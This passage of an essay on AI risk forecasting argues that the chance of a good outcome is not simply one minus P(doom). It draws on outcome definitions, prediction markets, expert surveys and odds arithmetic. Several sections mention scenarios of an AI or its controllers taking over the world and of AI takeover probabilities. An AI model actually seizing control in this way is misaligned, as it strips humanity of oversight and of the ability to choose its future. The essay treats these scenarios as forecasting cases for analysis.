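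One answer is that a forecast can already take the forecaster's own actions into account. You can be nearly certain that you won't say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, although it is entirely up to you. Also, hardly anyone has much control over the fate of the world. One critic of Harms estimates that P(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his own best and worst possible behaviour. Harms replies that people act as members of groups, and that what a whole country says and expects does matter. This seems right for heads of government and of AI companies, but for most other people the critic has the stronger argument, at least on the question of what to believe.

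Another answer is to separate how likely success is from how hard to try. The captain of a school football team playing an exhibition match against professionals should try hard to win and look for unusual tactics, but would be foolish to expect victory. Harms's critics accept that many listeners mix up the two. If so, the problem is partly in how people hear forecasts, and a speaker can add a sentence about what would improve the odds.

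Restating the forecast as the probability of a good outcome does not answer Harms's objection. A husband who tells his wife they have a 92% chance of still being married in five years will not reassure her much, because he is still talking about the marriage as something that happens to them. Reporting the chance of flourishing at least gives people something to aim for, but a low figure could discourage them as much as a high P(doom), and a high one could persuade them that nobody needs their help.

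### Asking a different question

Yudkowsky suggests asking people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction, instead of asking for a probability. This would have worked well with Ann and Ben, because Ann would have described a slowdown and Ben would have had no policy to propose. One commenter reports that an argument about free speech made no progress until he described the rules he wanted for social media, and he and his opponent found they agreed.

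Other commenters found the question hard to answer. They asked whose policy he meant, since a treaty, a US regulation and a change of heart at the top AI companies differ greatly. They also asked why one policy should be both necessary and sufficient, when several partial measures might together be enough, and whether a policy had to cut the risk to 10% or to 1% to count as "preventing" it. A defender compared the question to asking how to fix a door, and said that if the answer is to replace the hinge, it doesn't help to add that a new hinge has only some probability of working. His opponent replied that history is much harder to fix than a door, and gave the example of someone in 1920 asking for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for 50 years.

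It is even harder to name the minimum policy that would be enough for flourishing than the one that would be enough to prevent extinction. A ban on superintelligence might prevent extinction by AI, and a government could write one, but nobody could name a minimum policy that would be sufficient for a wonderful future.

Harms would rather ask what has changed someone's mind. He imagines a pessimist, Gloomer, who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. Gloomer then learns of a promising safety technique and moves to 9 to 1. His P(doom) has gone from 99% to 90%, so he still sounds hopeless, but the evidence was strong enough to divide his odds of extinction by 11. Someone who asked only for his current figure would not hear about the technique.

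A good-outcome figure shows Gloomer's change of view more clearly, because a tenfold rise in the chance of survival, from 1% to 10%, is much harder to overlook than a fall in P(doom) from 99% to 90%. The doom figure is clearer for an optimist whose P(doom) falls from 10% to 1%, because the chance of survival rises only from 90% to 99%. The odds change by a factor of 11 in both cases, whichever outcome is reported.

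## What would count as a good outcome

There are at least four candidate definitions of a good outcome. Ord's existential security is about risk, while the other three are about value. Forethought's is a mostly-great future. A question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, is titled *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* and has its own definition of "okay". In 2022 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published a seven-grade scale, developed with his colleague Rob Bensinger, that runs from strong utopia to strong dystopia. The third grade from the top, "pretty good", seems a natural minimum for a good outcome.

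| Definition | What has to be true | By when | Measured against | In whose judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential security (Ord) | Existential risk, added up over all time to come, is low | No date | The best futures now open to humanity, which must stay open | Whoever estimates the risk |
| Mostly-great future (Forethought) | The future has at least 50% of the best feasible value | No date, since the whole of history counts | A future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, with extinction as zero | The correct moral view or, for people who doubt there is one, their own view after ideal reflection |
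| Okay outcome (Manifold) | The future has at least 20% of attainable value, and people now alive escape death and other awful fates | The question closes in 2200 | What a well-handled transition to superintelligence would achieve | Humanity's idealised wishes and, in practice, whoever settles the question |
| "Pretty good" or better (Soares) | The future is at least as good as a reachable universe full of fairly happy lives | No date | The life of a typical fairly happy person in 2022 | Each forecaster, by their own values |

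The demanding part of existential security is that the risk has to stay low. As *What is existential security?* explains, a risk of 1% per century would be a great improvement on today's, but at that rate humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be:

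(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%

Ord describes a risk budget that all generations have to share. The annual risk does not strictly have to keep falling, because a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

*No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought paper by Moorhouse and MacAskill, measures the value of futures by asking which gambles would be worth taking. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin flip between the near-best future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of the other one. So a future falls short of mostly great if it would be worth risking on a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the bar for a mostly great future is high, although most people would refuse that gamble if they already had a happy and prosperous world, which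 suggests that the bar is low. They think it is high because they suspect that value works like a product. Suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on each of happiness, freedom, diversity and fairness, but 0.05 on how it treats digital minds. Its average score is 0.73, but the product is only 0.03.

"Okay" on Manifold refers to cosmopolitan value, meaning value judged from a standpoint that welcomes strange minds and ways of life. The standard is what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. The condition about people now alive has an exception if today's civilisation collapses and a wiser one replaces it, in which case the outcome counts as okay even if many current people die. Traders assume an okay outcome and bet on the reason for it, so the 17% on the leading answer is not the probability that things will turn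 out okay.

Soares's top grade, strong utopia, requires 95% of the future's potential value, but he describes his middle grades in words, without percentages. A forecaster can judge whether a future is better than a universe of fairly happy lives without knowing what the best possible future looks like. Soares gave rough probabilities for each grade in four scenarios, such as one where superintelligence shares our ideals and one where it does not, but he did not combine them into a single figure for the future as a whole.

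### A comfortable order that nobody chose

Suppose an AI, or a small group of people who control one, takes over the world without bloodshed. Everyone survives in comfort, but under a new order that nobody chose and nobody will ever be able to change.

Ord probably would not call this world secure, even if its risk of extinction is low. In his Future of Life Institute interview he defined humanity's potential as the value of the best worlds it could realistically bring about, and an existential catastrophe destroys almost all of that value. If the order rules those worlds out, the catastrophe has already happened, and the remaining risk is low only because little is left to lose. But in *The Precipice* he describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". A comfortable life has some value, so the order is a catastrophe compared with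 what humanity could have had, but perhaps not compared with a future of no value.

Forethought's answer depends on what the order does with its power. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a dictator whose regime never ends. The resulting society could be anything from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wants. The size of the society matters too. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a future that never leaves the Solar System, so a comfortable order that kept everyone on Earth would have far less than half the best feasible value. People whose moral views put a low ceiling on value would disagree, because on those views a few billion contented people might already be close to the ceiling.

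How a social order came to power can also count against it. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so someone can hold that no future imposed by a dictator could be near-best, however benevolent the dictator. He leaves that judgment to each moral view.

His viatopia seems to exclude the order more firmly, because a viatopia has to be able to steer itself towards a near-best future. But his precise definition includes any society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A permanent order certain to be worth 60% would qualify, although it could never reach the 90% that Forethought counts as near-best.

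To count as okay on Manifold, the order would have to clear the 20% bar, which it could do only if it covered much more than Earth. Being unable to choose would matter only if it counted as an "awful fate". One listed answer describes an AI that nobody managed to align but whose strange motives happen to lead it to fill the universe with cheerful conscious life, while people now alive do fine. That would count as okay, although nobody chose it. On Soares's scale, an order that filled the reachable universe with fairly happy people would be "pretty good". If it left everything beyond Earth empty, it might drop two grades to "unconscious meh", which is also his grade for a universe that a misaligned AI has turned into tiny molecular squiggles.

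Whether the comfortable order counts as a good outcome therefore depends mainly on how many galaxies it reaches, and none of the four definitions rejects it simply because people did not choose it. Many people would find that odd, because they would care much more about whether they could vote the order out than about how many galaxies it reached.

This outcome may not count as doom, either. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for the mildest scenario they would still call doom. In one option, which is close to this case, an AI takes control without bloodshed and gently stops people from settling space, while human welfare rises fast. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. The poll's organiser did, because of the long-term value that humanity would lose. The sample is tiny and came from a community that thinks about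 these questions unusually often, so the result is weak evidence of what other people think.

### Security without flourishing, and flourishing without security

A safe world can be mediocre because the measures that make it safe may also make it worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists could soon use engineered diseases to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce diversity and entrench authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. The authors split the effect of any action into two parts:

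change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Suppose a world government would raise P from 0.99 to 1 but lower K from 100 to 95. The expected value, P × K, would fall from 99 to 95, even though someone who reported only P would record an improvement.

The example depends on the risk lasting only one century. If terrorists posed the same 1% risk in every later century, humanity would probably be gone within a few tens of thousands of years without the world government, and it would be worth giving up 5% of the value of a much longer future to prevent that. So even people who care only about flourishing need to know whether a risk is temporary.

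The opposite case is a free, rich and happy world that keeps inventing dangerous technologies. A steady 1% risk per century would give it a 50% chance of catastrophe within about 69 centuries. Whether this world counts as flourishing depends on whether the definition covers a moment or a whole history. Alexander estimates the chance that the world looks like utopia in 2100, which could happen even if everyone died in 2150. Forethought judges whole histories, so a brilliant century followed by extinction would score very badly on any view that values a long future.

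Ord's plan to reach security first and choose among futures later works only if security leaves the good futures open, and the comfortable order does not. Soares has another objection to playing safe. If humanity never built superintelligence, he would put the odds at four to one that aliens, or an AI that aliens had built, would eventually overrun it. Few forecasters would think to include aliens in an estimate of existential security, but if the definition covers all time, they have to count every risk.

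### Checking the forecasts

If everyone dies, nobody is left to score the forecast or pay the winners, so traders on a prediction market have a reason to bet against extinction whatever they believe. Another Manifold question, *If humanity survives to 2100*, avoids this problem by applying only if humanity survives. Its creator promises to ask experts in 2100 what probability people should have given, in 2023, to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. But those experts will all be survivors, and people who survive a risk may underrate it.

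Security has the opposite problem, because people could go a thousand years without a catastrophe and still not know whether they were secure. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is either 1% or 0.01% per century. The chance of ten centuries without a catastrophe would be about 90% in the more dangerous world and 99.9% in the safer one. That outcome is only about 1.1 times as likely in the safer world, so someone who initially thought the two worlds equally likely would raise their probability of being in the safer one from 50% to about 52.5%.

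Flourishing is even harder to check, at least when it is measured as a share of the best feasible future. Someone in 2200 could see how people were living but would have to guess how well things could have gone. Soares's grades are a little easier to check, because people can compare lives in 2200 with lives in 2022.

Past cases do not help much either. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the usual comparisons for extinction by AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because they provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasts of a good outcome also lack comparable past cases, because no civilisation has reached existential security or a near-best future.

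Forecasters therefore need proxies. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), co-written by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recommends scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. In one version, reciprocal scoring, forecasters are randomly divided into groups, and each group is rewarded for matching another group's estimates. This is meant to make working out the truth each group's best strategy, since the other group is trying to do the same. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), people under reciprocal scoring gave significantly more accurate answers than people with no reward for accuracy. They did slightly worse than people whose rewards depended on the true answers, but not significantly so.

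Those tests used questions with known answers, but the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied the approach to human extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Its superforecasters were people with excellent records on short-term questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts put the risk of extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

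This may mean that people who understand their opponents' arguments are less afraid. But most superforecasters gave low estimates, and people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone who shared the majority view could have guessed it without understanding the opposing arguments. If the majority was wrong, the scoring favored people who shared its mistake.

Another kind of proxy is an earlier event that would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly shift the interviewees' views on AI risk. The team then rated each question by how much people would learn from its answer about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

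People could do the same for flourishing. MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk and a wide choice of possible futures. Some of these could fairly easily become questions with dates, such as whether the first treaties on dividing up resources in space will have expiry clauses. But people would have to agree that a yes answer makes a good future more likely.

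### Whether the terrible is easier to agree on

Ord argues that it is enough for now to avoid the worlds that are clearly among the worst. The history of utopias supports this view. MacAskill points out that past generations felt sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that many of the societies they imagined now look dystopian.

But people also disagree about what is terrible. *No Easy Eutopia* lists moral views on which the present world is already a catastrophe. Many religious believers think most people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to the destruction of species and ecosystems, and socialists to extreme inequality. Some of these groups would welcome changes that others would mourn. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not claim that any of these views ranks today's world below extinction, so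 the disagreement is about serious flaws, not the very worst outcomes.

People also agree about good futures more than the history of utopias suggests. When psychologists asked people in Australia, China, the UK and the US to describe an ideal society, most answers fitted one of four types: modern and green, primitivist, futurist or religious. These ideals are hard to combine, since a primitivist would not enjoy a futurist's world. But most people would probably consider a future without hunger, war or untreated disease good, even if it was not their ideal. "Good" seems much more contentious than "terrible" partly because philosophers tend to set the bar for good close to the best possible future, where people disagree most.

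The reply that doom is just as unclear is true for some definitions of doom but not others. Greaves found four broad approaches to defining existential catastrophe, and the arguments for preferring one to another were often far from conclusive. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that humanity could permanently lose 99% of its potential and still have an unbelievably good future, though that loss should probably count as an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. He would call the loss drastic only above about 99.999%. As another possible cut-off, he suggested a future worth no more than a thousand times the happiest billion lives of 2024.

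He faces the same difficulty as Forethought and Manifold. An existential catastrophe is a loss of most of what the future could have been, and a mostly-great future keeps most of it, so anyone who cannot say how good the best future would be will struggle to recognise either. Extinction avoids this difficulty. Its closest equivalent among good outcomes is probably something more modest than flourishing, such as everyone alive in 2100 having enough to eat and being able to vote out their government.

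## Why the chance of a good outcome is not one minus doom

Once a forecaster has decided what counts as doom and what counts as good, every other future is a middle outcome. As long as no future is both good and doom, the three probabilities add up to 100%, so:

P(good) = 1 − P(doom) − P(middle)

Subtracting P(doom) from 100% gives the chance of a good outcome only if P(middle) is zero, as it is in Amodei's 25% and 75%. Otherwise, it gives only an upper limit. Someone with a P(doom) of 10% could then put the chance of a good outcome anywhere below 90%.

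Suppose Carla and Dev both have a P(doom) of 10%. Carla thinks a world that survives the arrival of advanced AI will almost certainly use it well, so she puts 5% on middle outcomes and 85% on a good one. Dev expects bad institutions to prevent that, so he puts 70% on middle outcomes and 20% on a good one. Removing all the risk of doom could add at most 10 points to Dev's chance of a good outcome, while better institutions could add up to 70. He and Carla would probably want to spend money on different things, even though they have the same P(doom).

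The ceiling is more useful when doom is likely. If someone's P(doom) is 95%, their chance of a good outcome is at most 5%, whatever probability they give the middle. A good-outcome figure limits P(doom) in the same way. A 75% chance of flourishing means that P(doom) is at most 25%, but Dev's 20% could also come from someone who puts doom at 80% and gives the middle no probability. If someone publishes only a low chance of flourishing, readers can't tell whether that person expects a catastrophe or a disappointment.

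The chance of a good outcome also depends on how good a future must be to count. Suppose Eve rates futures by their share of the best feasible value. She puts 10% on doom, 30% on futures worth 10% to 20% of the best, 25% on those worth 20% to 50%, 20% on those worth 50% to 90%, and 15% on anything better. If a good future needs at least 20% of the best feasible value, the threshold in Manifold's question about okay outcomes, her chance of one is 60%. It is 35% with Forethought's 50% threshold for a mostly great future, and 15% with its 90% threshold for a near-best future. Her P(doom) is 10% in all three cases.

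### Five worlds

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes five ways AI could turn out without giving probabilities for them. Forecasters have since estimated the probabilities. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is about which world will exist at the start of 2050, and the table shows the forecast when 230 people had taken part. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* covers 2150, and the site's moderators will judge the answer.

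| World | What happens | Forecast for 2050 (Metaculus) | Forecast for 2150 (Manifold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI runs out of steam and, like nuclear power, leaves most of its promise unfulfilled | 11.8% | 10% |
| Futurama | AI brings a revolution as big as the industrial one, remains a tool and does far more good than harm | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | The revolution is as big, but it brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite | 24.7% | 9% |
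| Singularia | AIs improve themselves, outgrow us and treat us like benevolent gods | 20% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | AIs outgrow us and cause our extinction | 16.5% | 7% |

On the Metaculus figures, one minus the chance of Paperclipalypse is 83.5%, but the two worlds that most people would call good, Futurama and Singularia, add up to only 47.1%. AI-Fizzle and AI-Dystopia make up the other 36 points or so. The gap did not close as more people took part. Once 245 people had made a forecast, the figures were 30.6% for Futurama, 19% for Singularia and 24.4% for AI-Dystopia, so the two good worlds still totaled just under half.

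These figures depend partly on how people classify the worlds. Someone who would be happy for AI to remain an ordinary technology might count AI-Fizzle as good, which would raise the chance of a good outcome from 47.1% to 58.9%, still well below one minus doom, at 83.5%. Someone who thinks AI-Dystopia would never end might count it as an existential catastrophe, which would raise their P(doom) from 16.5% to 41.2%. One minus doom would then fall to 58.8%, but their chance of a good outcome would remain 47.1%.

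The Metaculus forecasters also seem to think a good outcome and a bad one are roughly equally likely, however far AI advances. If AI remains a tool, the world is either Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and the chance of Futurama, the better one, is 27.1 ÷ 51.8, or about 52%. If AIs outgrow us, the world is either Singularia or Paperclipalypse, and the chance of Singularia, the better one, is 20 ÷ 36.5, or about 55%. On Manifold, the same two chances are 80% and 84%. The two sites differ by less than 10 points on doom but by 27 points on a good outcome, which has a 47% chance on Metaculus and 74% on Manifold.

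Neither forecast is strong evidence about the future. The creator of the Manifold question thinks that 2050 may be too early to tell which world we are in, and that both dates are too distant to attract people who bet for profit. Aaronson and Barak chose extreme cases and warned that the world could end up as a mixture of them or move from one to another. A forecaster who expects a mixture still has to divide the probability among the five answers.

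They also point out that people might disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, much as they now disagree about whether modern capitalism has mainly lifted billions out of poverty or mainly entrenched inequality. When John Preskill asked in the comments which world covers everyone becoming a cyborg, Aaronson replied that it depends on whether you think life as a cyborg would be heaven, hell or neither.

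Another commenter, Isaac Grosof, would count a future as Singularia if any beings in it led joyful and fulfilling lives, even if none of them were human. For someone who agrees with him but defines doom as human extinction, a future can count as both good and doom, so the formula at the start of this section fails. Suppose such a person thinks there is a 60% chance of extinction, with happy successors in a third of those cases, and a 30% chance of a good future with humans in it. Their chance of a good outcome is 20% + 30% = 50%, while one minus doom is only 40%.

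### Christiano's three remainders

Paul Christiano's estimates from 2023 show how much the remainder depends on which bad event someone subtracts. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out how he builds up each figure:

- **AI takeover, 22%.** There is a 15% chance that AIs built by humans take over, and a 7% chance that those AIs do not but that smarter ones they build do.
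- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, 20%.** An AI takeover accounts for 11%, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for 9%.
- **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI, 46%.** This includes the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia or driving ourselves crazy.

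Subtracting each from 100% gives 78%, 80% and 54%. The 78% includes the 9% in which most people die for other reasons and the 15% in which humanity ruins its future some other way. Subtracting those as well leaves 54%. Christiano warns that his answers vary from day to day and have about half a significant figure, so the exact values don't mean much. But 54% and 80% differ because they are based on different events, and more precise estimates would not change that.

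Even 54% is an upper limit, because a future can be bad without being irreversible. A commenter on the forum post imagines a 10% chance of utopia and a 90% chance of an immortal dictator, nicknamed Cyber-Caligula, who rules for a thousand years before humanity gets another chance. If the odds were the same each time and nothing else went wrong, humanity would almost certainly reach utopia eventually, but only after an average of nine such tyrannies, or 9,000 years. Someone who subtracted only irreversible disasters could report a chance of a good future close to 100%. The commenter thinks the sensible response to a 10% chance of utopia would be to slow down and try to improve the odds.

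### Two peaks or a spread

Subtracting the probability of doom from 100% would nearly give the chance of a good outcome if the future had to be either wonderful or worthless. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes a very simplified story of this kind, common on LessWrong, in which someone builds an incredibly powerful AI. The result is roughly utopia if people have solved the problem of aligning it, and otherwise everyone dies. A graph of this forecast would have one peak near 0% of the future's possible value, another near 100%, and very little in between.

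*Beyond Existential Risk* calls the assumption of two peaks Dichotomy and traces it to Bostrom. He thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories". He suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path, much as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. One objection is that an immortal dictator might learn what is truly valuable and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments so that they don't change his mind.

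Dichotomy might also hold if value has a ceiling low enough that most futures in which humanity survives come close to it, but high enough that the present world does not. Value seems to have no matching floor, since it is hard to imagine a hell so bad that making it ten times bigger would not make it much worse. Bad futures could therefore differ enormously in how bad they are.

The last argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. A future devoted to the best use would then be in the upper peak, and nearly every other future would have a value close to zero. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best things may be far better than the rest. But perceived brightness and loudness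 grow much more slowly than the light or sound itself, which suggests the opposite. The paper is agnostic about this argument.

Even if the two-peak view is right, it does not justify subtracting an ordinary P(doom) from one to get the chance of a good outcome. A free and happy world that never found the best use of its resources would be in the lower peak, along with extinction, so one minus the chance of extinction would be much higher than the chance of reaching the upper peak. The subtraction works only if "doom" covers everything in the lower peak, and few people would use the word for a free and happy world.

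There are also two general reasons to doubt Dichotomy. One is that different groups may end up dividing the resources of space. If a third of those resources go to people who use them in the best way and the rest produce little of value, the future has about a third of its possible value. The share could as easily be a tenth or a half. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper's argument, replies that dividing space among a vast number of groups would average out their differences, so all surviving futures would be worth about the same. In that case, the chance of a good outcome would be close to one minus doom if that value were high enough to count as good, and close to zero otherwise.

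The other reason is uncertainty about whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 20% either way and gives Dichotomy a 50% chance. If it is true, there are no middle outcomes and the chance of a good one is 80%. If it is false, they put 60% on middle outcomes and 20% on a good one. Overall, they should put 30% on middle outcomes and 50% on a good one. So even someone who finds Dichotomy quite plausible should not calculate the chance of a good outcome by subtracting the chance of doom from one.

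Another commenter defends a weaker form of Dichotomy. They think most arrangements that could permanently keep humanity from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, and they count these as existential catastrophes. They accept exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not. Their view would make middle outcomes rare, but only because P(doom) would include many futures in which nobody dies.

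The writer of the essay against a strongly bimodal forecast expects the future to look more like the present, as a compromise between many parties, and gives four reasons:

- AI will probably become powerful gradually, so weaker AIs will have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before any AI could permanently disempower humanity.
- AI's abilities are uneven, so there could be superhuman AI mathematicians and scientists that are not superhuman at much else.
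- People will find it much easier to trade with AIs than is often supposed.
- Alignment may be relatively easy, but humanity is unlikely to pursue anything as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition.

The first three reasons mainly support a lower P(doom), and someone who accepted them could still put nearly all the remaining probability on utopia. The fourth supports the essay's conclusion more strongly, because easy alignment shrinks the lower peak and modest ambitions shrink the upper one. The writer calls the list "quick and dirty" and puts no numbers on it, but it leads to advice that someone looking only at P(doom) might overlook, such as making sure that what AIs produce is beautiful and varied as well as correct.

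### Halving the risk

Even if there were no middle outcomes, so that each probability was one minus the other, a change could look large in one and tiny in the other, as it did for Gloomer, the pessimist in Harms's example. Cutting the chance of doom from 2% to 1% halves the risk but makes survival only about 1% more likely. Cutting it from 99% to 98% reduces the risk by only about 1% but doubles the chance of survival.

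The same problem arises in medicine. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses a trial of blood pressure drugs in which treated patients were 0.6 times as likely as untreated patients to have a stroke within five years, but only 1.05 times as likely to avoid one. Both ratios describe a fall in risk of 4.5 percentage points, from about 11% to about 7%. The 0.6 was the same for patients at high and low risk, but it meant a fall of 8 points for those at high risk and 0.6 points for those at low risk.

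In *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (1958), the physician and statistician Mindel Sheps proposed that whom we count should depend on whether the treatment helps or harms (Huitfeldt, 2022, *Mindel C. Sheps*). A vaccine can help only people who would otherwise have caught the disease, so the natural measure is the share of those cases it prevents. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have lived, so the natural measure is the share of those people it kills.

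Her rule works well for doom. Suppose a safety technique would rescue half of the worlds otherwise heading for doom and never harm the others. An optimist's P(doom) falls from 2% to 1%, and a pessimist's falls from 98% to 49%. They agree that the technique halves the risk, but the chance of survival rises by about 1% for the optimist (from 98% to 99%) and more than 25-fold for the pessimist (from 2% to 51%). Now suppose a reckless launch would ruin a tenth of the worlds that would otherwise be fine. The chance of survival falls by a tenth for both, from 98% to 88.2% for the optimist and from 2% to 1.8% for the pessimist. But the optimist's P(doom) rises almost sixfold, from 2% to 11.8%, while the pessimist's rises only from 98% to 98.2%.

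So it makes sense to describe safety measures by their effect on the chance of doom, and new dangers by their effect on the chance of survival, whichever figure someone prefers to report. The rule is harder to apply when an action both reduces danger and adds to it, for example if a safety technique also tempted companies to build dangerous systems sooner. Huitfeldt accepts that real treatments rarely work in only one way.

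### Log odds

Ratios of probabilities can also give impossible results. If someone puts the chance of survival at 98% and hears that a measure makes survival 1.05 times as likely, the new chance would be 102.9%. Odds ratios avoid this, and inverting the odds ratio for an outcome gives the odds ratio for avoiding it. In the stroke trial, the treatment multiplied the odds of a stroke by 0.57, so it multiplied the odds of avoiding one by 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75.

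Yudkowsky used odds in a LessWrong post of 1 April 2022, which may or may not have been a joke. He argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to survive AI, and that people should therefore aim to help it "die with dignity". He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival:

log odds of survival = log₂(P(survival) ÷ P(doom))

Each doubling of the odds adds one bit to the log odds. If the chance of survival goes from 1% to 2%, the odds go from 1/99 to 2/98, which is 2.02 times as high, and log₂(2.02) is about 1.01 bits. If doom falls from 2% to 1%, the odds of survival go from 98/2 to 99/1, which is the same ratio and so the same gain in bits. Measuring the log odds of doom instead would only change the sign.

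One more bit doubles the odds, which adds far more percentage points in the middle of the range than near zero. It takes someone at 50% (odds of 1:1) to 67% (2:1), a gain of 17 points, compared with about one point for someone at 1%. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, where extra effort makes the most difference. Log odds gave him a way to count progress after he came to think the chance was close to zero.

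The scale suits evidence better than actions. By Bayes' rule, people who agree on how strongly a discovery favors survival should all add the same number of bits, whatever they believed before. Gloomer's evidence added about 3.5 bits for him, and it should add the same for an optimist. But the safety technique that rescues half of all doomed worlds adds about 1 bit for the optimist whose P(doom) was 2% and 5.7 bits for the pessimist whose P(doom) was 98%, even if they agree completely about how well it works.

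Log odds of survival, like P(doom), don't distinguish middle outcomes from good ones. Suppose a treaty cuts Dev's P(doom) from 10% to 5%, but only by making a mediocre and lasting world order more likely. His odds of survival rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a gain of about 1.1 bits, but his odds of flourishing are still 1 to 4.

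## What surveys that ask about good outcomes have found

Carla, Dev and Eve are invented, as are their probabilities for middle outcomes. The best evidence about real people comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its survey asks for the chances of a good outcome and a terrible one in the same question.

The 2024 results still seem to be unpublished. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that they were coming soon. In March 2026 the creator of Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) was still waiting for them so the market could be settled. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper comparing AI models with human experts, takes its human figures from the 2023 survey.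 The newest published answers appear to date from October 2023, and opinions may have moved a lot since.

### One question, five outcomes

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues; journal version published October 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. In the key question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five outcomes to show how good or bad they expect the overall long-run effect on humanity to be.

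The table shows the 2023 results alongside the medians from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues that offered the same five outcomes. The median is the middle answer when all answers are sorted from lowest to highest.

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median, 2019 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 27% | 25% | 29% |
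| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Total | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The means in the last column come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). On average, the researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a 9% chance, which leaves 91% for everything else, but they put only 23% on an extremely good outcome. The other 68% went to the three outcomes in between. Amodei's and Musk's figures leave no probability for intermediate outcomes.

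If "on balance good" also counts, the chance of a good outcome rises to 52%. That is still far below 91%, because the neutral and mildly bad futures have a combined probability of 39%.

"Extremely good" is also a looser standard than most that philosophers have proposed. Flourishing could grow rapidly for a century and then stop, which would fall far short of Forethought's mostly-great future. The two extremes are not symmetric, because extinction is permanent and rapid growth can stop. The survey did not include a question about existential security.

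### Optimists who take doom seriously

Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so about a third of all respondents held both views. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. In all, 64% of the researchers gave both extremes some chance.

The survey also asked some researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. This question is closer than the five-way question to what Yudkowsky wanted people to ask, because it is about what to do. Although a majority of respondents to the survey thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones, fewer than half of those asked about speed chose faster progress.

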